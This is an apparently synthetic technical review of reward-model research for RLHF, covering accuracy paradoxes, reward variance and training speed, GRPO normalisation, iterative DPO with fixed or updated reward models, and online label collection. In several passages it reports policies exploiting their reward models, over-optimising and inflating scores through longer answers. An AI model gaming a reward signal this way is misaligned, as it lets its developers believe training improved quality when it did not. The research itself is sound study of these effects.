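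In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well six reward models identify answers that suit a particular user. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against each one. Before training, the policy's answers scored an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the reward model. After PPO, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, and two of the six policies scored lower than before training.

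InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model had the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54%, but produced the second-best PPO policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and PPO result was 0.37, which could easily be chance with six reward models, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. They also trained without a KL penalty, which made it easier for the policy to exploit its reward model.

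Larger reward models can still help a modern policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best Arena-Hard scores after a correction for style, and about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest, while coding results differed by less than 1%. The 7B reward model tended to reward longer answers. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 policy trained with POLAR-7B, a new kind of reward model, did 6.7% better across 20 benchmarks than one trained with a 72-billion-parameter alternative. POLAR also gets a reference response to compare against, so part of its advantage comes from extra information.

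### What a plateau means for the bottleneck

Malik and colleagues' plateau may be due to a threshold: once a reward model gets the direction of most updates right, enough training reaches much the same policy, and better rankings add little. If so, replacing PairRM with ArmoRM may have crossed that threshold. PairRM's RewardBench score of 59.2% is below the 76% to 86% range of the nine reward models on the plateau, and ArmoRM's is above it. A still stronger reward model might then have added much less than the switch to ArmoRM did. However, the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed benchmark score. Ivison and colleagues' 13B UltraFeedback reward model scored only 61.0% on RewardBench, yet it produced nine tenths of the gain that the 70B one did.

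The plateau may also come from something other than the reward model. In Ivison and colleagues' maths results, the 70B reward model picked a correct answer from 16 samples 67% of the time, but the policy trained with it using PPO reached only 58%. The policy could produce better answers and the reward model could identify them, so something in the training limited the result, and the prompts were part of it. With prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set, the best policy reached 62%. Weaker reward models led to smaller gains from such prompts, so a stronger reward model may help only after a developer has also improved the prompts.

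Averaging over many tasks can also hide real differences. Factuality hardly changed with any of the preference data that Ivison and colleagues tried, so including it in the average dilutes any effect of the reward model. Human voters, however, noticed differences between policies trained with reward models that all scored well on RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues also trained fairly gently, using a KL penalty, and they picked the best checkpoint, which hid any later decline. Under those conditions, the over-optimisation curves predict that reward models of different strength will give similar results. Ma and colleagues removed the penalty and got policies that differed by a factor of four, so a developer who plans longer or less restrained training cannot assume the plateau will hold.

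## Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, extra reward model accuracy eventually stopped helping. Two other groups report that a more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy, at least for part of training. One group's evidence is thin and comes from small, old models. The other group supports its result with a proof, and the result depends on how far apart the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which accuracy doesn't measure.

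### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train T5-small, T5-base and T5-large (about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters) to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Each reward model scored one quality of the answer and was based on Longformer-base, an encoder of about 150 million parameters built for long texts. Chen and colleagues varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for between two and several thousand steps. They then evaluated the policies with separate reward models.

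| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in PPO (%) | Accuracy of the evaluating model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69 | 69.6 |
| Factuality | 64–77 | 77.8 |
| Completeness | 44–70 | 70.9 |

For every policy size and every quality, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues plot the policies' scores as three-dimensional surfaces instead of tabulating them, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was.

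There are several reasons for caution. The evaluating models are barely more accurate than the best reward models in the test, so when the two disagree about a policy, there is little reason to trust the evaluator more. The listed settings include only one random seed, and each result is the highest point on a surface built from many runs. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would fail to produce the best policy nine times in ten by chance.

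Chen and colleagues' explanation is also weak. They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards better suited to the task. But compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. If all three patterns count as "better suited", almost any pattern could. They acknowledge using only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results are a reason not to assume that the most accurate checkpoint is the best to train against, but they don't show that moderate accuracy is better in general.

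### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a more precise account. Their central quantity is reward variance. For a prompt x, it is

Var(x) = average of ( r(x,y) − average r )²,

where the policy writes the responses y. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the variance is close to zero, even if the tiny differences put the responses in perfect order.

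The theorem concerns how long training takes to raise the average reward by a chosen amount γ. Let V be the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time t then satisfies

t ≥ C / V^(1/3),

where C depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its weights. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. Accuracy appears nowhere in it. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

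The proof starts from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights. Each response contributes to it in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. For any distance c, responses that score within c of the average contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the remaining responses to V/c², where V is the reward variance, so they contribute at most an amount proportional to V/c². Setting c = V^(1/3) balances the two terms, so the gradient's magnitude is at most a constant times V^(1/3).

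The rest of the proof shows that a small gradient cannot grow quickly, because the variance V can grow only at a rate proportional to V^(4/3), which is very slow when V is small. The policy therefore stays close to its starting point for a long time, during which neither the gold reward nor the proxy reward can change much.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress. C shrinks with the square of the response length, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny for responses of several hundred tokens. The proof therefore establishes the direction of the effect, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is large enough to matter.

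### An example with four responses

Suppose a policy writes four responses, A to D, with equal probability. A "narrow" reward model ranks all four correctly but scores them within 0.03 of each other. A "wide" reward model ranks B and C in the wrong order but spaces its scores further apart.

| Response | Gold reward | Narrow reward model | Wide reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
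| B | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The narrow model ranks all six pairs correctly and the wide model ranks five correctly. The narrow model's scores differ from their mean by 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, so their variance is 0.000125. The wide model's scores differ from their mean by 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, so their variance is 0.085, which is 680 times as large.

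To see which trains faster, take the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable weight per response. At the first step, the average gold reward rises at a rate of

sum over responses of π(y)² · (gold − average gold) · (reward − average reward),

where π(y) is the probability of response y. This comes to 0.0008 with the narrow model and 0.0188 with the wide one. The less accurate reward model therefore improves the policy about 23 times as fast at first.

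Both models rank A highest, so with enough training both would lead the policy to write A. If the wide model had swapped A and B instead, training with it would still start about 19 times as fast as with the narrow one, but the policy would end up writing B, with a gold reward of 0.6. Training with the narrow model would eventually reach a higher gold reward.

### Accuracy alone does not order reward models

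Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow because it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Another reward model improves the policy quickly because it scores one good response much higher than the rest, even though it puts all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, that second model could rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly.

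Nobody would train such a reward model on purpose, but a more general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models produce fast improvement and others slow. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. Less accurate reward models are usually more prone to over-optimisation, and their advantage comes early in training.

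The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the variance is taken over that policy's own responses. Suppose one policy often writes good response A and almost never good response B, while a second policy does the opposite. A reward model that scores only A highly will give varied scores to the first policy's responses and nearly constant scores to the second's, and one that scores only B highly will do the reverse. No single leaderboard can rank these two reward models correctly for both policies. This may be part of why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

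### Tests with ArmoRM as the gold reward

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five proxies on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. They also built a muted version of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which lowers the variance without changing how responses to the same prompt are ranked. Before training, they rescaled every reward model to the same overall standard deviation.

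| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM, muted | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

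They then trained the policy with RLOO, the reinforcement learning method NVIDIA used in its experiment. Muted ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, training against a proxy also raised ArmoRM's score more than training against ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall, as in the over-optimisation experiments.

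The rescaling sets each reward model's total variance, across prompts and responses together, to one, so the variance in the table is the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is low, at only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts receiving higher scores than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

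Across the five proxies and muted ArmoRM, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, which here is half a pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain, and the average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training, partly because the same change in the policy produces a larger gain when a reward model's scores are more spread out.

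These correlations are less convincing than they look. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary proxies in the same order, so comparing those proxies doesn't reveal which one helped. Only muted ArmoRM separates the two, and it could hardly have trained the policy quickly because it gives almost no signal on half of the prompts. In a repeat with a Pythia-1B policy, where the five proxies had similar variances, the correlation with gold reward fell to 0.26. The early lead over unaltered ArmoRM is better evidence, and it was even larger in that repeat.

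### Different policies, different reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train six policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the other rows give the gain in ArmoRM's rescaled score, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
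| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The clearest example is Llama-3.2-1B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B beat a reward model that scored 16 points higher on RewardBench. The gap of 0.042 is several times the variation between runs. However, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also did best for four of the six policies, including all three with about 3 billion parameters, although its lead on one of the four was within the noise. Someone who couldn't test several reward models could reasonably have chosen the benchmark leader here.

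High variance alone did not ensure a large gold gain either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy. But it gave the smallest gold gain for four policies, probably because it correctly ranked only 64–68% of pairs of the policies' own responses.

### Which methods use the size of the scores

Reward variance doesn't directly affect plain DPO, which uses only the ranking. In the four-response example, the narrow and wide reward models would produce the same training pair, A over D. The theorem therefore can't explain the gains from replacing PairRM with ArmoRM in the SimPO experiments, or why the labeller with the higher RewardBench score produced the worse policy in He and colleagues' DPO runs. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for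 it.

PPO and RLOO use the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by a constant raises their variance, but in preliminary runs this did not change the trends. Razin and colleagues point out that when variance is low, random sampling error may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the scores amplifies that error too. The optimiser may also matter, since they used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of any uniform rescaling.

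They also repeated one Pythia-1B experiment after dividing each reward model's scores by their typical spread across responses to the same prompt. The gold gain's correlation with the original variance fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while its correlation with accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With only six reward models, this is weak evidence that accuracy matters more once the average spread is equal.

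Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, goes further and normalises every prompt separately. Its advantage is the same as Dr.GRPO's, except that it also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

In the four-response example, GRPO's normalisation changes the narrow model's advantages for A to D to 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the wide model's to 1.37, −0.34, 0.34 and −1.37. The two sets are now about the same size, so the wide model no longer benefits from its larger spread of scores, but it still mistakenly ranks C above B. As a result, the narrow model raises the gold reward about 13% faster at the first step. The drawback is that if four equally good responses receive slightly different scores by chance, GRPO scales those differences up to about the same size.

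In Razin and colleagues' GRPO runs, RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer had a clear lead on Llama-3.2-1B, where the differences among all four reward models were within the noise. The choice of reward model still mattered for Pythia-1B, where GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave a gold gain of 0.131 and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B only 0.067.

### ArmoRM's narrow scores

ArmoRM's scores fall in an extremely narrow range. Nadaf (2026) compared it with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on about 695 RewardBench pairs in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models. The table shows the average size of the score difference between the two responses in a pair. The last column multiplies ArmoRM's figures by 80 so that its helpfulness figure matches Skywork's.

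| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM | ArmoRM × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.4 | 0.08 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 9.4 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| Correctness | 4.5 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Verbosity | 5.2 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

Skywork and ArmoRM were about equally accurate on Nadaf's small diagnostic set, at 93.5% and 94.2%, so the roughly hundredfold difference in the scale of their scores is little guide to which one ranks better. The scale matters for PPO if a developer swaps one model for the other and keeps the same KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so with β = 0.05, a score difference of 0.05 changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of 2.7. A difference of 5 changes them by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the penalty places practically no restraint on the policy. Multiplying the scores by 80 has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by 80, so this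 part of the problem is easy to fix by adjusting β.

Rescaling ArmoRM's scores by a single multiplier does not remove the difference in the correctness row. ArmoRM's gap there is still only about a third of Skywork's, so training on its scores would push a policy less toward correctness relative to helpfulness. This comparison is tentative because ArmoRM's figures are heavily rounded, and the library by default computes ArmoRM's score along the average of its 19 rating directions, without the gate. RewardBench pairs also come from many different models, so these gaps do not measure the reward variance of any particular policy.

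### Raising the variance and classifying the errors

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to apply the theorem. Their method, GRPOVI, replaces the scores in each GRPO group with the highest-variance scores that stay within a fixed range, keep the same average when weighted by the starting policy's probabilities, and never reverse the order of two responses. The new scores always take at most three distinct values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. With a Pythia policy, groups of eight responses and ArmoRM as the gold reward, GRPOVI reached a higher gold reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. This held for both reward models they tried, over four repeats.

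The theorem does not fully explain that result, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any overall increase in spread. GRPOVI must therefore help by changing the relative gaps between scores, which is not always an improvement. In the four-response example, GRPOVI with a range of 0 to 1 would turn the narrow model's scores into 1, 1, 0.06 and 0, removing the distinction between A and B. After GRPO's normalisation, the first step would raise the gold reward about an eighth more slowly than with the original scores.

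Shang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Razin's, showed that relative gaps can matter under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two checkable instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction satisfied, and the other gave one point only when the response satisfied both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

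Their comparison of reward models is broader than Razin and colleagues'. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO against 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking when every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward, since training would normally make those responses less likely. But its correlations with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. A developer who measures accuracy on the right prompts and allows for harmless mistakes may therefore still need a trial run to find out which reward model will produce the best policy.

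## Several rounds with a fixed or an updated reward model

A reward model's accuracy depends on which model generated the responses it scores, so it may be less accurate for a later version of the policy than for the starting one. This matters most in iterative training, where the latest policy generates new responses before every round. Developers can keep the same reward model throughout or update it as the policy changes. With a fixed reward model, most of the measured gain comes in the first round. Updating can help a lot, but the best evidence for it comes from an experiment in which a much larger model supplied new labels.

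### How a fixed reward model's errors build up

Suppose the reward model's scores r stay fixed and every round finds the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If each round measures the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, the multipliers compound. After T rounds, the probability of a response is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( T · r(x,y) / β ).

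Three rounds with a penalty of β therefore end at the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/3. In the earlier example with three responses, where the proxy swapped the top two, one round at β = 0.5 raised the average gold reward from 0 to 0.29. A second round would lower it to 0.23, a third to 0.14, and after five it would be 0.05. It falls because each additional round gives more weight to the same mistake in the reward model.

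Keeping the original checkpoint as the reference in every round prevents this compounding in theory. In practice, training never reaches the ideal policy in one round, so the policy can keep moving and start writing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early Anthropic run to show how far a policy can move. The average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy exceeded exp(25), or about 70 billion.

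### Three rounds with PairRM

Several projects in 2024 ran multiple rounds with PairRM as a fixed judge. An early example was Snorkel AI's Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, for which Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which uses PairRM to estimate how often each response would beat the policy's other responses, then makes the frequent winners more likely. After three rounds of SPPO, the win rate reached 28.5% with the Mistral model and 38.8% with Llama-3-8B.

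Part of SPPO's gain came from longer responses. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that the Mistral model's responses averaged 1,565 characters before SPPO and 2,163 after it. The model's raw win rate rose from 15.8% to 31.0%, while its length-controlled win rate rose less, from 19.4% to 28.5%.

After the third round of SPPO, PairRM could evidently still identify better answers than the policy usually gave. Using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the trained policies raised their scores further.

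Bai and colleagues report round-by-round results for plain DPO, SELM and their own method, COPO. SELM adds a term that steers the policy towards potentially high-reward responses, and COPO adds a bonus for responses unlike those already collected. In each round, the policy writes one new response to each prompt in a new portion of UltraFeedback. PairRM ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form a pair.

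COPO's bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is how often a response has appeared. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so a small network estimates N. Each time a response appears, the network learns to predict a fresh random string of +1s and −1s. If a response has appeared once, the network can reproduce the string, and its squared outputs average 1. If a response has appeared four times, the network's best prediction is the average of four unrelated strings, and its squared outputs average 1/4. The average squared output therefore estimates 1/N. Because the network's input is the language model's features rather than the exact words, similar responses add to each other's counts.

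The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent, with the average response length in characters in brackets.

| Policy and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | 20.5 (1,598) | 22.1 (1,717) | 22.2 (1,717) |
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 20.5 (1,624) | 21.8 (1,665) | 24.3 (1,694) |
| Zephyr-7B, COPO | 26.4 (1,633) | 27.2 (1,655) | 26.9 (1,739) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 30.9 (1,979) | 33.9 (1,939) | 33.2 (1,930) |
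| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 31.1 (1,956) | 33.5 (1,919) | 34.7 (1,948) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO | 33.7 (1,959) | 34.3 (1,939) | 35.5 (1,930) |

Llama-3 started at 22.9%. The first round added 8 to 11 points and the second added 0.6 to 3.0. The third changed the score by −0.7 to 1.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from benchmark noise. COPO's Zephyr policy wrote longer responses in the third round, and its length-controlled score fell slightly while its raw win rate rose. Bai and colleagues suspect that the exploration bonus encouraged the extra length, since longer responses are more likely to look new.

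The slowdown cannot be attributed to PairRM alone, because Bai and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the first round to 3 × 10⁻⁷ and then 10⁻⁷. A policy trained at a fifth of the original rate will change less regardless of its labels. The number of prompts also mattered. With the same reward model but only 20% of the data, three rounds of DPO brought Llama-3 to 28.2%, five points less than with all the data.

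Three rounds of DPO also did not cause the forgetting that users noticed in the SimPO models. Llama-3's score on grade-school maths rose from 76.7% to 80.1% over those rounds.

PairRM was still used for this kind of training in 2026. *S-SPPO* (2026) runs three rounds with PairRM as the labeller, and also uses PairRM's comparisons on held-out prompts to choose the checkpoint for the next round. An error in PairRM can therefore harm both the labels and the choice of checkpoint.

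### The same rounds with another reward model

Bai and colleagues also repeated two of their Llama-3 runs with ArmoRM instead of PairRM. The final score rose from 34.7% to 39.2% with SELM and from 35.5% to 41.8% with COPO. They suggest that COPO gained more because it explores a wider range of responses, and ranking these requires a more accurate reward model. That is plausible, but the two gains differ by less than 2 points.

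Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM gained 4.5 and 6.2 points here, less than the 7.9 points for DPO in the single-pass SimPO experiments, which started from the same policy. The gain should have been larger here if PairRM's errors had built up badly over the rounds. The smaller gain is only weak evidence against a large build-up, because two of the three responses to each prompt always came from the fixed dataset and the last round changed the policy very little. Bai and colleagues give only final scores for the ArmoRM runs, so the gap may have grown or shrunk over the rounds.

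Absolute scores from different papers are too confounded to show whether extra rounds help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.2% after three rounds of DPO with PairRM in Bai and colleagues' experiment, and 40.3% after a single pass with PairRM in the SimPO experiments. This difference does not show that extra rounds do harm, because the two teams built their pairs differently and used different training settings. Even the starting model scored 22.9% in one paper and 26.0% in the other.

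Dong and colleagues ran a cleaner test with larger reward models. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate good answers, then put it through three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. In every round, the policy wrote several responses per prompt at two sampling temperatures, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Training used all the pairs collected so far, with the original checkpoint as the reference. Their main reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on which ArmoRM's developers later built. They compared it with UltraRM-13B and with a version of their own model that penalises length:

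adjusted score = r(x,y) − 0.001 × (number of characters).

With this penalty, a response that is 500 characters longer has to score 0.5 higher to rank equal.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 LC (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average length | Grade-school maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3 8B with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 |

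The policy trained with UltraRM scored 10.6 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.8 lower on Arena-Hard than the one trained with the Llama-3 reward model, although UltraRM is the larger model. Ordinary offline DPO had reached 22.5% and 22.4% on these benchmarks, so three rounds with UltraRM brought little or no improvement over it. UltraRM was much less accurate on reasoning in RewardBench, at 62.4% against 86.4%. It also favoured longer responses more, with an average correlation between score and length of 0.19 against 0.06. Training loss was lower with UltraRM despite the worse policy, perhaps because a simple bias is easier to learn than a more complicated judgement.

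The length penalty changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.8 points, nearly two thirds as much as the choice between the two reward models did. It also lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points, but Arena-Hard did not correct for length, so it is unclear whether the penalty improved the policy. Dong and colleagues observe that repeated rounds amplify length bias. This makes sense because a slight preference for length in every round leads each new policy to write somewhat longer responses than the last.

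The released model was chosen after people read its answers to a random selection of prompts, not on benchmark scores alone. One version reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard but did much worse on academic tests.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compares a Bradley-Terry reward model with its proposed general preference model, which represents each response as a vector instead of a single score and so allows circular preferences. SPPO and GPO, the paper's own method, both improved over successive rounds with either reward model, but had higher raw win rates with the general preference model under the same settings. Raw win rates favor longer answers, so this doesn't establish that the general preference model gave better labels.

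### New labels between rounds

Developers can also collect labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model before continuing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this using a gold reward model in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation became less severe from round to round because each retrained reward model came closer to the gold model. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

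Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, presumably because it discards what the policy learnt from an earlier reward model's mistakes, but it limits how far optimisation can go. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, which halved their training time, and saw no loss of quality. However, their reward model never changed, so restarting would not have given the policy a better reward model to learn from.

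*D2PO* (2024) spreads a limited budget of labels over the training run. The new labels train a discriminator, which serves as the reward model and labels many more responses for DPO. A separate Bradley-Terry reward model and a separate DPO-trained model worked about equally well as discriminators. A third version, in which the policy judged its own responses, failed to converge on two tasks, including mathematics, and did poorly on another, but was the best of the three on a fourth. The authors suspect that the noisy labels used to train the policy also damaged its ability to judge.

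Bai and colleagues report that D2PO scored 20.1%, 22.0% and 22.0% over three rounds, while DPO with PairRM scored 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2%. At face value, a discriminator trained for the purpose did about as well as PairRM. They write that they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for D2PO, but the DPO scores match their Zephyr results exactly. If D2PO ran on Llama-3, which started at 22.9%, it made the policy slightly worse. Because of this uncertainty, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

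### Updating both models continuously

The largest reported benefit from new labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy with a reward model of about the same size. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated the human rater. They compared four schedules:

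| Schedule | When the reward model learns from new labels |
|---|---|
| Offline | Once, from labels on the starting policy's responses |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels, with both models retrained from their starting points |
| Online | After every 64 labels |
| Online with directed exploration | After every 64 labels, on pairs chosen to be informative |

In the online versions, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two responses per prompt. The reward model learns from these verdicts straight away and then supplies the signal for the policy. For response Y in a pair with Y′, the signal is

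P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge.

Asghari and colleagues added the nudge because earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 60% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals for Y and Y′ are +0.1 and −0.1, so training pushes Y up as strongly as it pushes Y′ down. A nudge of ε = 0.01 changes the signals to +0.11 and −0.09, so on balance training makes the policy's own responses more likely. They show that this prevents the collapse but do not explain why.

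Directed exploration adds 100 small output networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each network estimates which response would win, and the rater sees the pair on which the estimates vary most. For a question about a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice gives information about the right answer.

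With directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels did offline. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline, but they extend two fitted curves far beyond the data to get that figure.

A tenfold saving in labels need not mean a large difference in quality, because extra offline labels add so little. If Aouad and colleagues' law held here, the best achievable gain would be only about 11% larger with 200,000 labels than with 20,000. The simulated rater also decided the final win rates, so policies could score higher by learning its quirks. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learnt reward model assumes. Human choices follow that model less closely, so the saving could be smaller with real people.

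Still, the result helps explain why NVIDIA's learnt reward model failed, since NVIDIA trained it only once, on the starting policy's responses. Of DeepMind's four schedules, the one that trained its reward model this way was the least efficient, and the online versions improved on it without a larger reward model.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model. Their best version beat offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online method that used a reward model. A reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to many other responses. In their design, it scores 2,048 responses for every batch of 64 comparisons, while the rater sees only 128.

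### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two methods from 2026 try to keep the reward model up to date without any new outside judgements. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal state. As the policy processes a response, its last layer produces a vector for each token. An attention module lets the reward model draw on these vectors and produces a second summary of the response. The score then comes from a mixture:

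(1 − ω) · (summary that uses the policy's vectors) + ω · (the reward model's original summary).

At step t of T, ω is ½ + ½ · cos(πt/T), but never below a fixed minimum. So the reward model starts with its original summary and gradually relies more on the policy's vectors.

After every policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the reward model's output layer, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. For each prompt, it treats the response the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term encourages scores that make some responses stand out from the rest of the group.

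Training a reward model on its own rankings seems circular, because if it ranks a bad response above a good one, the loss widens the gap between them. The model can correct such a mistake only indirectly, through what it learns from other pairs or from the policy's vectors. Huang, Xia and colleagues tested several versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The first two columns of scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last is the win rate for summaries written by a Pythia policy, all in per cent.

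| Reward model during RLOO training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further on UltraFeedback labels, then fixed | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the output layer updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Policy's vectors added, but no updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

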